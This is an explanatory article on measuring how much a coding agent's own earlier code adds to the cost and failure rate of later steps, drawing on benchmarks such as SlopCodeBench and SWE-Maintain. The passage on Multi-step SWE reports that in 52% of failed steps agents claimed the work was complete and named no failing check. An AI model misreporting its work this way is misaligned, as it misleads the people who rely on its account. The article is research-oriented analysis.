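# Measuring how much a coding agent's early design choices add to its later work

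## Why a single run cannot show what early shortcuts cost

Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut in a program causes when someone has to change the program later. A developer who pastes a block of code into three places, instead of writing one shared function, finishes sooner but has to make every later correction three times. Coding agents can create the same kind of debt. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code in a repository over many actions. Developers now ask an agent to build a component and then extend it over many requests, so more and more of the code it works on is its own. When a late request fails, or takes twice as much work as an early one, the agent's early shortcuts may be the reason, but the record of a single run is not enough to tell whether they are.

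The debt metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), which describes a financial program that a small team grew from a prototype, rewriting its mature parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute the team spends on code that is not quite right counts as interest. Immature code "may work fine" and satisfy the customer completely, so Cunningham was not describing bugs. The interest is the effort the team spends when it changes the code. An ugly program that nobody touches again requires no such effort, so the size of a debt depends on the later change as well as on the code.

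Most studies of agents on growing codebases use the same layout. The researchers divide a project into a sequence of tasks on the same codebase, called steps here and checkpoints, rounds or milestones in some studies. For each step, the agent receives a written specification and the starting codebase, which is the code as it stands when the step begins. After the agent stops, the researchers run hidden tests, which the agent never sees, to decide whether the step is solved. Many benchmarks also include a reference implementation, which is code for the earlier steps that is known to pass those steps' tests. It is usually the developers' own patches or a solution by the benchmark's authors.

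Hidden tests are convenient for scoring coding agents and for training them. *If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026), an essay for the software company Earendil, explains that running tests yields a clear signal, whereas judging how sloppy code is often takes human intuition and taste. But the tests don't measure how much work later changes will take. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026, a step earns 1 if the program passes every check and 0 otherwise. With few exceptions, the checks use only the program's external interface. This makes the grading fair, since a correct solution loses no credit for its internal structure, but it also gives the same reward to two codebases that behave alike today, even if the next request takes twenty lines in one and a rewrite in the other. Training an agent on this reward one step at a time therefore doesn't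 teach it to prefer the first. Adding up the rewards of all the steps helps somewhat, because a later failure then lowers the total, but extra hours spent on a step that passes still don't affect the score.

### A searcher that starts with Python

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem called code_search to show how two such codebases come about. In the first of its five steps, the agent writes a command-line program that searches a directory for exact strings or regular expressions and prints one line per match. The specification has the program scan only .py files and lets a rule name only one language, Python. The second step adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that match the structure of code instead of its text. The user writes a fragment with placeholders, and the program finds every piece of code with that shape, which in practice takes a parser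 for each language. The fourth step adds selectors and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

Suppose one agent hard-codes Python's file extension and conventions into the search loop, and another puts everything that depends on the language behind a small interface. Both can pass the first step, because its tests only run the program on Python files and compare the output. The specification does hint that other languages may follow, since each rule has an optional list of languages. Orlanski and colleagues expect the first agent to face cascading rewrites at the second and fifth steps and the second agent to avoid them. Most programmers would expect the same. But the example only illustrates the benchmark's design, and they did not measure how much work the fifth step takes from each kind of start.

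### What SlopCodeBench recorded

The benchmark has 36 such problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. The specifications describe only what a user of the program can observe, and the agent chooses the architecture. Every checkpoint runs in a fresh container, and only the workspace carries over. The agent keeps no memory of its earlier conversation, so it has to work out its past decisions from the code.

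Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, up to OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, on the Python version of the problems. No model solved any problem from start to end. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict solve rate, at 14.8%. A strict solve requires the code to pass all tests of the current checkpoint and of every earlier one, so one mistake at the second checkpoint can make all the later ones fail even if the new work is right. When only the current checkpoint's own tests were counted, GPT 5.5's solve rate was 28.1%. The mean cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times from the start of a problem to its end.

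Newer models have barely raised the strict score. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, an undated leaderboard from a company that supports the project, lists 34 runs. GPT 6 Astra leads with 16.33%, three checkpoints more than GPT 5.5. GPT 6 Sol scored 15.31%, GPT 6.1 Sol 14.80%, Opus 5.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol 14.29% each, and Fable 5.1 13.27%. The list has no runs of GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, which appear on the company's other leaderboards.

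Besides solve rates and cost, the benchmark tracks two properties of the code. Erosion is the degree to which a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and so rises with every branch and loop. Each function f gets a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f),

and erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a CC above 10. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines. Both run from 0 to 1.

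Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (a trajectory is one agent working through one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In a problem called forge, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven command-line flags with seven copies of the same pair of branches. Human code also erodes, but less. Across 473 open-source Python repositories, erosion averaged 0.34, versus 0.68 for the agents, and it rose over time in 53% of the repositories that could be compared.

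Erosion describes the code itself and is at best loosely related to debt, the extra work that code causes later. In the benchmark's own data, the correlation between erosion and the cost of the next checkpoint is 0.167, and the correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate is effectively zero (−0.018). On Snorkel AI's list of 34 runs, the run with the highest erosion (GPT 6 Sol at medium effort, 0.789) also has the second-highest strict solve rate.

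An experiment with prompts supports the same conclusion. Orlanski and colleagues tested three models with two alternatives to a plain instruction to solve the task. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as giant functions, needless defensive checks and long if/else ladders. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan before coding and to refactor at the end.

| Model | Prompt | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
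|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
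| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code cleaner from the first checkpoint on, but it mostly degraded about as fast as without the prompts. Neither prompt raised any model's strict solve rate, and the cost per checkpoint rose by 12.1% on average. If erosion were a good proxy for debt, halving it should have made later work cheaper.

That inference is weak, though. The prompts require extra planning and tidying at every checkpoint, which could hide a saving at the late ones. Each combination was also run only once, and the changes are small. GPT 5.5's fall from 14.8% to 9.2% amounts to 11 of 196 checkpoints, and the changes for the other two models amount to six at most. So the experiment does not show that clean code is worthless to an agent, only that we cannot infer from a quality score how much messy code adds to an agent's later work.

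### Three rival causes

Some of the 2.2-fold rise in cost is probably interest, the extra cost that early shortcuts add to later work. But three other causes would raise the cost, or make late steps fail, even for an agent that had never taken a shortcut.

Later tasks may take more work because they are harder. In code_search, the second specification amounts to a table of file extensions and a language filter. The third calls for structural matching in three languages, with optional placeholders and repeated placeholders that must match the same text each time. Any programmer would spend longer on the third, whatever the state of the code. Differences in difficulty can also hide the effects of early shortcuts. The fifth step adds three languages to a program that already handles three, so on a well-organised codebase it might well take less work than the third. In that case, an agent that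 spends the same effort on both would show no increase, even though its early shortcuts had added work to the fifth.

A codebase also costs more to work in as it grows, even when the code is excellent. An agent that starts each step without memory has to find its way through the existing code before changing it, so it has more to read as the code grows. The figures from SlopCodeBench fit this explanation better than they fit erosion: the number of lines of code correlates with the cost of the next checkpoint at 0.502, three times as strongly as erosion does. But a line count includes both lines that any program with these features needs and lines the agent copied when it could have shared the code. The copied lines are part of the debt, so only the necessary lines count as a rival cause.

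An agent may also fail a step because it could not do that step from any starting codebase. Results from Multi-step SWE suggest how often this could happen. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, each a request with a budget of two to four hours, and every step after the first starts from the agent's own code. The strongest of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed whole tasks in 18.5% of its attempts. But many attempts failed early, when the agents had written little code that could hinder them. In the first fifth of the steps, only 34.9% of attempts across all models had passed every step so far. Some failures also seem to reflect habits that an agent would have in any codebase. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and named no failing check or missing requirement.

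More runs of the same kind do not separate these causes from debt, because every agent goes through the steps in the same order. The demands of the specification, the size of the codebase and the amount of the agent's own code in it therefore tend to grow together. Averaging over 15 models gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of these factors, but it does not estimate their separate effects.

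In Multi-step SWE, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Earlier faults must explain some of this gap, since most of the test suites recheck earlier behaviour and an old fault can fail a new step. But a hard task or a weak model would also produce failures in a row, so the gap doesn't show how much earlier faults contribute. Zeng and colleagues recognise the problem and leave to future work a baseline in which each step starts from the reference solution to the steps before it.

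Orlanski and colleagues kept reference code out of their benchmark because replacing the agent's work with it between steps breaks the causal link between early decisions and later trouble. Their benchmark tests how agents cope with their own earlier decisions, so it needs that link. But measuring how much those decisions add to later work also requires a second run with the link broken, to compare with the first.

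## Stating the effect as a comparison of two starting codebases

Programmers usually explain the interest on technical debt by comparing two versions of a program. In *Technical Debt* (2019), the programmer Martin Fowler imagines adding a feature to a codebase with a confusing module structure. The feature takes six days but would have taken four with a clear structure, so the interest is two days. Fowler doubts that a team can measure this. The team adds the feature once, to the code it has, and can only guess how long it would have taken in the cleaner version.

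In *Quantifying TD Interest*, Arvanitou, Argyriadou and colleagues searched the research literature for formulas for calculating the interest. Of the more than 1,000 articles their search returned, six gave one. They say an exact figure would require a debt-free version of the same program, which doesn't exist, and advance knowledge of the changes people will ask for. Experiments with coding agents meet the second requirement because the researchers fix the sequence of steps beforehand. The reference implementation helps with the first because it is a second codebase from which the agent can do the same step, though it may have debts of its own.

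### Defining the inherited cost

Write Y(a, c, t) for the outcome when agent a does task t from starting codebase c. For success, Y is 1 if the agent solves the step and 0 if it doesn't. In an own-history run, c is the code the agent left after the earlier steps. In a reference-history run, the same agent does the same step from the reference implementation of those earlier steps. The inherited cost in success is the expected difference between the two:

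Δ(t) = E[Y(a, own code, t)] − E[Y(a, reference, t)]

E is the average over many runs. If the agent solves a step in 60% of own-history runs and 70% of reference-history runs, Δ is −10 percentage points, where the minus sign means a loss. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its main quantity the same way, with the subtraction in the same order.

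For effort, which researchers count in tokens, model requests or money, a ratio works better than a difference because steps vary so much in size:

R(t) = effort from own code / effort from the reference

A ratio above 1 means that the early design choices added work. Pan and colleagues take the logarithm of this ratio for each step, so that a doubling at one step balances a halving at another, and report the median. They include only steps that the agent solved from both codebases, because a failed run can stop early or late, which makes its token count a poor measure of effort. But if the early code is so tangled that the agent fails a step, the effort comparison leaves that step out, and a ratio close to 1 may only describe the cases where the early code did little harm. Studies should therefore report Δ alongside R.

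The size of Δ also depends on whether a solve must pass the tests from all steps so far, as in SlopCodeBench's strict main score, or only the new step's tests. Under a strict score, Δ includes the effect of inherited test failures, where the starting codebase already fails tests from earlier steps. Code debt is the inherited difficulty that remains when the starting codebase passes all earlier tests. It is the closest match to Cunningham's original idea of debt, which did not cover bugs.

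### Why one pair of runs is not enough

Statisticians call the two results in such a comparison potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman proposed the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to causal questions in general. A person with a headache has one potential outcome with an aspirin and another without it, and the difference is the effect of the aspirin on that person. But the person either takes the pill or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes, and medical researchers compare groups of people instead. Fowler's team also gets to observe only one outcome, but researchers can copy a coding agent's workspace, start the agent again without any memory of the first run, and observe the outcome from each codebase.

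The outcomes still vary from run to run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that changes one decision in an agent's run and lets the agent continue from there, to find which decision caused a failure. Because the model's choices are partly random, one change can lead to many different endings, so the tool reruns the agent many times and compares how often each ending occurs. Even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove this randomness, a hosted model can answer the same request differently because of rounding and the way the provider batches requests. The tool's basic operation is to draw the same decision again from the same model without changing anything, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance at that point.

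A comparison of codebases can include a similar check, in which the agent does the same step twice from identical code. Pan and colleagues get this check from the first step of each sequence, where neither history contains any earlier work. The two sets of runs differed by 1.8 points on that step, in favour of the own-history side.

An agent's early code also varies between builds of the same component, and one version may be much easier to extend than another. A hundred runs from a single saved workspace give a precise figure for that workspace, but they are weak evidence about the early code the agent usually writes. A claim about the agent requires averaging over many builds or many projects.

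Everything except the code has to match between the two runs, including the instruction, the model, the tools, the limits and the tests. If the own-history run kept its earlier conversation and the reference-history run did not, Δ would mix the benefit of remembering it with the effect of the code.

Runs from the two starting codebases must also be scored the same way. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for each agent, one from rounds that start from a reference solution and the other from whole sequences on the agent's own code. The second score counts a round as passed if any of four attempts passes it, but an attempt ends at its first failure and earns nothing for the rounds it never reaches. Subtracting one score from the other does not give Δ, because many of the passes missing from the second score are for rounds the agent never tried from its own code.

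### Two ways to swap the code

In reference substitution, researchers let the agent work through the early steps, then replace its code with the reference implementation and give it the next step. They compare the result with a run from the agent's own code. The difference is the combined effect of everything that differs between the two codebases, including poor structure, bugs, missing features and unusual file layouts. This method suits someone who wants to know how much an agent's record on a long project would improve if all its earlier work had been as good as the reference.

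Agent-code insertion works in the opposite direction. The researchers remove one piece of the reference codebase and replace it with a version the agent writes. The agent then does the next step from both this codebase and the untouched one. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this design. The researchers delete the bodies of a few functions, keep the functions' names and parameters, and accept the agent's replacement only if it passes the tests that the original passed. The difference between the two results shows how much one known piece of agent code adds to the later work when humans wrote the rest of the codebase. But because humans have already chosen the modules and interfaces, it does not show how well the agent would have chosen them.

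Researchers can also replace a single module of the agent's codebase with the reference version and leave the rest alone. This often gives a different figure from inserting the agent's module into the reference, because shortcuts interact. Suppose an agent has tied both the file scanner and the pattern matcher of a search program to Python, and a later step adds Go. If either shortcut alone is enough to make the step fail, inserting one into the reference causes the whole loss, but removing one from the agent's code recovers none of it. If the step fails only when both are present, inserting one causes no loss, and removing one recovers all of it. Shah describes this second case for decisions within a run. When a failure needs two bad decisions, each one looks fully responsible as long as the other stays bad, so the two effects add up to about twice the true total.

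The distance between the early code and the later step also matters. One way to measure the effect at step 5 is to replace all the code from steps 1 to 4 with the reference, which shows how much the agent's whole history adds to the work at step 5. Another is to replace only the code from step 1 and have the agent do steps 2 to 4 on the better foundation. This measures how much the first step's code adds to the work four steps later, including through its influence on everything the agent wrote in between. Shah calls this a total effect, because changing an early decision also means the agent makes every later one again. Those later decisions add noise, so a long-range effect takes more runs to measure than a short-range one.

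Pan and colleagues replaced the whole history and found a gap of 4.0 points when the code contained one earlier change by the agent, and 7.2 points when it contained two. Patel and colleagues stopped at the step right after the inserted piece, so they cannot tell whether the effect grows or fades over a longer project.

### Choosing the reference

Δ compares two codebases, so the same agent code can add a lot of later work relative to one reference and none relative to another. There are four realistic choices of reference.

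Developers' own patches are the easiest reference to obtain. Many benchmarks already start every task from them, and they are code that people wrote and kept. But they have problems, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge. The model may have seen the developers' code during training, which would make the reference easier to work with and exaggerate the measured effect. Some of the hidden tests also rely on names that the developers chose. Of the cases where the agent's starting code already failed earlier tests, 26% involved missing names, missing attributes or mismatched function signatures, so part of the measured effect may reflect the agent's choice of different names.

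The third problem probably works in the other direction, making the agent's code look better compared with the reference. To get short sequences of testable changes, Pan and colleagues skipped the commits between selected changes in 139 of their 200 later steps, up to 316 commits at a time. They also did not select pure refactorings as steps. Any tidying developers did between two selected changes is therefore missing from the reference, which can leave it messier than the real project.

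A reference solution written for the benchmark avoids the gaps in a project's history and is less likely to be in the training data, but its writer knows what comes next. EvoCode-Bench writes each chain of rounds as a whole, with its instructions, solutions and tests. Someone who knows that the fifth step of a search program will add Go, Rust and Java has good reason to put the language-specific code behind an interface in the first step. An agent that has seen only the first specification may sensibly choose something simpler. If the agent then struggles at the fifth step, some of the measured effect comes from not knowing the later requests, and it would be wrong to call that a shortcut. Shen and colleagues have reviewers check that a competent solution unlike the reference could pass the tests. This keeps the grading fair, but it doesn't prevent the reference's structure from anticipating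 later requests. A better safeguard is to have someone write each step's reference before seeing the next specification.

A refactored version of the agent's own code comes closest to Fowler's comparison, because refactoring changes the structure but not the features or behaviour. Chatzigeorgiou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues proposed such a comparison for human-written code in *Estimating the Breaking Point for Technical Debt*. Their tool searches for the best way to distribute a program's methods and attributes among its classes, using a score that rewards keeping related code together. For JUnit, a Java testing framework, it found that 330 refactorings would improve the score by 15.5%. From this they estimated that an average new version takes 33.9 hours on the actual design and would take 28.6 hours on the best one, so the interest is 5.3 hours.

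However, nobody added a feature to the improved JUnit. The 28.6 hours rest on the assumption that effort rises in proportion to the score, and the weak link between erosion and later cost in SlopCodeBench is a reason to doubt such assumptions. With an agent, researchers could test this directly by refactoring its code, checking that the tests still pass, and having it implement the next step from both the original and refactored versions. The person or tool doing the refactoring must not know the next step either, because that would reintroduce hindsight.

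Another agent's solution can also serve as the reference. Δ then compares two builders (the agents that wrote the early code) while keeping the extender (the agent that does the later step) the same. This helps someone choosing between agents, but it can hide debt completely. If both builders take the same shortcut, Δ is zero no matter how much later work the shortcut adds. A second build by the same agent is a useful control, because the expected difference is zero by construction and the spread of the results shows how much they depend on chance differences in the early code.

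### Branching without cutting the causal chain

Orlanski and colleagues kept reference code out of SlopCodeBench so that early decisions could go on affecting later steps. That is a reason not to replace the natural run, but researchers can leave it intact and use the reference code in a separate branch. The benchmark's formula for the natural run is

yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

where π is the agent, xᵢ is the specification of step i, and yᵢ is the workspace the agent leaves afterwards.

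Before any step, researchers can branch off a second run:

zᵢ = π(xᵢ, rᵢ₋₁)

Here r is the reference. The natural run carries on from yᵢ, with its whole history intact, and zᵢ exists only for the comparison.

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, used a very similar procedure to answer a different question, whether it is worth saving an agent's state in case it crashes. For each candidate moment, they continued the run twice, once with the saved state and once without it, and had the agent recover from the same failure both times. They ran the two branches in random order, in isolated workspaces, with the same agent settings and stopping rule. They could not fix the model's random seed, so they repeated the pairs.

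One of their results is a reason not to estimate the second branch from the log of the first. A second saved state, one step after the first, preserved work that had originally taken 41.8 seconds, but it saved no time on average because an agent that redoes work finds a new route. Similarly, the log of a natural run does not show how long the agent would have taken if it had started from better code.

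Applied to starting codebases, the procedure has five stages:

1. Run the agent through the steps in order and save the workspace after each one.
2. Before the step of interest, copy the agent's workspace and the reference for the earlier steps. Run the earlier tests on both copies to find inherited failures. Run the new step's tests too, in case one copy already passes them.
3. Give the agent the step from each copy, in separate containers and fresh sessions, with the order randomised. Repeat as often as the budget allows.
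4. Grade all the runs with the same hidden tests and record their effort.
5. Continue the natural run from the agent's own workspace. If there are several own-history runs, decide beforehand which one continues, since picking the best would make the agent's history look better than it is.

### An invented example in three steps

Suppose an agent has to build a program that reads bank statements. Step 1 covers one bank and prints monthly spending by category. Step 2 adds a second bank, whose files have a different column order and date format. Step 3 finds transfers that appear in both banks' statements and counts each one once. The agent tends to refer to columns by their position throughout the program, while the reference first converts every row into a common record.

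A research team has the agent build the program 100 times. In each build, the team branches a reference-history run before step 2 and another before step 3. Step 1 has no earlier code, so the team runs it a second time from an empty directory. A step counts as solved if its own tests pass. All the numbers are made up.

| Step | Solved from own code | Solved from reference | Δ (points) | Effort ratio R |
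|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 of 100 | 91 of 100 | −1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 | −15 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 45 of 100 | 75 of 100 | −30 | 1.3 |

The −1 at step 1 is due to chance, since both sets of runs start from nothing. At step 2, starting from its own first-step code lowers the agent's success rate by 15 points. It fails 30 of 100 runs from its own code and 15 of 100 from the reference, so about half of its failures would remain even if it started from the reference. In the builds where both runs solved the step, the agent typically used 40% more tokens when it started from its own code. With 100 runs on each side, the 95% interval for the −15 difference is about −26 to −4. With 20 on each side, it would include zero.

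From step 2 to step 3, the agent's success on its own code drops by 25 points. Success from the reference also drops, by 10 points, because finding matching transfers is harder than reading a new file format or because there is more code to read. The other 15 points are the growth of the inherited cost from −15 to −30. The natural runs alone would not separate these two parts of the drop. The effort ratio falls slightly, from 1.4 to 1.3, but the code has not necessarily become easier to extend, because the builds with the worst code now tend to fail and drop out of the ratio.

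One more run per build splits the −30 into two parts. The team takes the workspace that each reference-history run left after step 2 and has the agent do step 3 from there, so the starting code combines the reference for step 1 with the agent's own work on step 2. Suppose the agent now solves step 3 in 60 builds. That is 15 fewer than from the full reference, a drop due to the step-2 code the agent writes on a good foundation. It is also 15 more than in the natural runs. This difference is due to the agent's own step-1 code, including any clumsy workarounds that code led it to write at step 2.

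These figures still depend on who wrote the reference. If its author knew about the second bank while writing step 1, the choice of a common record may reflect that knowledge more than skill. The team could ask a programmer who has read only the first specification to write another version, and then repeat step 2 from it. If the agent solved the step in 75 builds from that version instead of 85, Δ would shrink from −15 to −5, and two thirds of the original gap would have come from the author's knowledge of the second bank.

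## Replacing the agent's whole earlier history with the developers' code

The figures in the bank-statement example were invented. Pan and colleagues ran much the same comparison on real projects with SWE-Maintain, their October 2026 benchmark, which uses the developers' patches as the reference. They then split the results to find out how much of the loss comes from inherited test failures and how much from code debt.

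### How SWE-Maintain works

The benchmark has 100 sequences of three steps, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each step is a change that the project's developers made, with an instruction for the agent and a set of hidden tests. Some of the tests fail before the developers' patch and pass after it, so they check the new behaviour. Others pass both before and after the patch, and check that existing behaviour still works.

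Pan and colleagues also applied the developers' patches in order and checked that all the tests collected so far passed after each one. Without this check, a score that includes earlier tests could penalise an agent for a change the developers made on purpose, because a test for the old behaviour would fail however good the new code was. The check also confirms that the reference code passes every earlier test when a step begins, so if one of them fails after a reference-history run, the agent broke it during that run.

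The two sides share all the code that existed before step 1. At step 2 they differ by one change, and at step 3 by two. Every step starts in a fresh session, and only the repository carries over. If an agent produces no valid change, its next step starts from the unchanged codebase, without the feature.

Pan and colleagues tested five systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In four of the systems (Mini-SWE-Agent, SE-Agent, OpenHands and Claude Code), the model explores the repository and chooses its own actions. In the fifth, Agentless, the model follows a fixed routine of locating the fault, writing a patch and checking it. Ten combinations of system and model, each with 200 later steps, would give 2,000 pairs of runs, but one combination lacks two of the sequences, which leaves 1,996.

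### What the agents lost

When only the new step's tests counted, all ten combinations solved fewer later steps starting from their own code than from the developers' code. The average fell from about 45.6% to 40.0%, a loss of 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). When the earlier tests also had to pass, the rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a loss of 14.0 points. No combination kept more than 24% of its sequences fully working through all three steps.

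Both sides start from identical code at the first step, where they differ by 1.8 points (interval 0.0 to 3.7). Whether this difference comes from chance or bias, it is in the opposite direction to the later losses, so it can't explain them.

The loss on the new task grew from 4.0 points at step 2 to 7.2 at step 3, but the own-history runs alone don't show this. The third steps were easier, so average success in those runs rose from 35.1% to 44.9%, which could be mistaken for a sign that the agents were coping well with their own code. Success from the developers' code rose more, from 39.1% to 52.1%.

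It is less certain that the gap widens with every change an agent makes. It was larger at step 3 in seven combinations, equal in two and smaller in one, and about two thirds of the average growth comes from Mini-SWE-Agent with its two models. The gap can also be larger on easier steps because there are more successes to lose. As a share of the success rate with the developers' code, it grew from about 10% to 14%, a milder increase than in raw percentage points.

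### Counting the pairs that disagree

Each later step has one run from each side, so every pair has one of four outcomes. Under the strict score, which includes the earlier tests, the counts are these:

| | Solved from own code | Not solved from own code |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved from the developers' code** | 325 | 346 |
| **Not solved from the developers' code** | 66 | 1,259 |

The two runs had the same outcome in 1,584 of the 1,996 pairs, so the whole difference between the success rates comes from the 412 discordant pairs, where the agent solved the step from only one of the two codebases. In these pairs, the agent succeeded from the developers' code 280 more times than from its own, and 280 of 1,996 pairs is 14.0 percentage points.

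McNemar's test measures how likely such an imbalance would be by chance. If the starting codebase made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either codebase. We'd then expect the developers' code to come out ahead in about 206 of the 412 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 10. It came out ahead in 346, almost 14 standard deviations above that.

When there are fewer discordant pairs, researchers often use an exact version of the test, which adds up the probabilities of all coin-toss results at least as uneven as the observed one. The exact version tends to miss real differences. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result.

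Many discordant pairs are due to luck. If an agent solves a step half the time, half of its pairs will be discordant even when both runs start from the same code. This luck cancels out in the average over many pairs, but a single discordant pair doesn't prove that one codebase was better. We can estimate how many discordant pairs to expect from luck alone by counting them at step 1, where the codebases are identical. The average difference at step 1 can't be used for this, because it may be close to zero even when many pairs are discordant.

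McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, and in SWE-Maintain they aren't. The 1,996 pairs come from only 200 different steps in 50 projects, or about 40 pairs per project. If agents often break a particular test in one project, many of that project's pairs may differ in the same direction, and McNemar's test would count them as separate evidence.

*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* deals with the same problem in medical research. The study matched each patient with a relative, and each pair answered many questions. The ordinary test would have understated the uncertainty, so the researchers used an adjusted version that first finds the net disagreement within each pair and then compares the pairs.

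Pan and colleagues deal with it by resampling whole projects at random, with replacement, keeping each project's steps together. They recalculate the difference for each of 10,000 resamples, and the spread of the results gives the interval. For the 14.0-point loss, it runs from 11.9 to 16.1. Treating all the pairs as independent would give about 12.1 to 15.9, so the correction is small.

The interval may be too narrow. The resampling is stratified by system and model. If this means a separate draw of projects for each of the ten combinations, the interval accounts for similar results within a project for one combination, but not for all ten having worked on the same steps. Using one draw of projects for all ten combinations, and keeping every run from each drawn project, would account for both. With a wider interval, the loss of 14.0 points would surely still be distinguishable from zero,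 but some of the finer results below might not be.

### When the inherited code already fails

To find the source of the loss, Pan and colleagues ran the earlier steps' tests on the agent's code before each later step began. In 1,349 of the 1,996 cases, or 68%, at least one test already failed.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Solved from developers' code (strict) | Solved from own code (strict) | Difference, strict | Difference, new task only | Solved only from developers' / only from own code |
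|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 | 308 / 13 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 | 38 / 53 |
| All later steps | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 | 346 / 66 |

The two groups add up to the totals once each counts in proportion to its size:

strict score: (1,349 × −21.9 + 647 × 2.3) / 1,996 ≈ −14.0

new task only: (1,349 × −7.6 + 647 × −1.4) / 1,996 ≈ −5.6

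The first group therefore accounts for more than the whole strict loss, and the second slightly reduces it. On the new task alone, the first group accounts for about 92% of the loss.

The −21.9 comes partly from the scoring. Under the strict score, a step that starts with a failing test counts as solved only if the agent also repairs the old fault. The instruction doesn't mention the fault, and the agent can't see the test. Agents ended up with every test passing in only 25 of the 1,349 cases, so a step in this group was almost certain to count as failed, even if the agent did the new task perfectly. One mistake at step 1 can therefore count as a failure at all three steps. The strict score is still the right one for someone who has to use the program, because the old feature is broken, but it doesn't measure how much harder the new work has become.

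The −7.6 comes closer to that, since it ignores the earlier tests, but it still covers several kinds of problem. In 28% of the cases, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so it started without a feature that the developers' code had. Another 26% are the naming mismatches mentioned earlier, which may not be real faults. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. For these cases alone, Pan and colleagues found a loss of 4.4 points on the new task, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.7. Wrong behaviour in the inherited code therefore seems to hinder new work, though by less than the headline figure for the group.

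An example from unidiff, a library that reads the text files in which programmers exchange code changes, shows how this can happen. The first task was to add a helper called from_string, which accepts the contents of such a file as text. The developers wrapped the text so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead split the text into lines, which dropped the character that ends each line, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make the library's main constructor accept text too. The agent passed when it started from the developers' code, because it used their wrapping method. When it started from its own code, it copied its line-splitting into the constructor and failed for the same reason as before.

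These requests were also consecutive in the real project. According to Debian's *History* file for the package, the helper was added in version 0.5.4 (May 2017) and the constructor change in version 0.5.5 (January 2018). Each starting point was run only once, so the agent might have split the lines whichever code it started from. The mechanism is still plausible, and an agent that uses its own earlier code as a model will repeat a clumsy but correct design as readily as a bug.

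### When the inherited code passes

Pan and colleagues used the 647 cases without inherited failures to test for code debt. Before drawing a conclusion, they checked whether the agent's earlier changes had already completed some of the later tasks by accident, which would make its code look like a better starting point than it was. This had happened in 10 cases, and environment errors prevented the check in another 18. Excluding these 28 cases leaves 619.

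In this group, the agents did 2.7 points better under the strict score when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' (interval −0.5 to +6.1). They solved 53 steps only from their own code and 36 only from the developers'. The advantage may well be due to chance, since the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.09 and the mid-p variant about 0.07. Pan and colleagues put more weight on the lower end of the interval, which rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. They conclude that agent code that keeps earlier tests passing is as good a starting point as the developers' own.

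The score for the new task alone supports a weaker conclusion. On the same 619 cases, the agents scored 1.1 points lower when they started from their own code than from the developers' code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. The two scores differ because agents that started from their own code were less likely to break an earlier test. This is a real advantage, but its cause is unclear. The new task's score more directly measures whether the agent's code makes the next feature harder to add, and its interval allows for a loss of nearly four points.

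There is also no sign of debt in the agents' effort. On the 325 steps that agents solved from both codebases, they used a median of about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code than from the developers' code, though the figure for OpenHands was 19%.

Pan and colleagues then asked what distinguishes the 53 cases where the agent's code helped from the 36 where it hindered. They compared the agent's earlier change with the developers' patch for that step on six properties:

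- how many more lines it changed
- how far it touched different files
- how far it touched the functions that the next developers' patch would modify
- how hard its branching and nesting made the code to follow (cognitive complexity)
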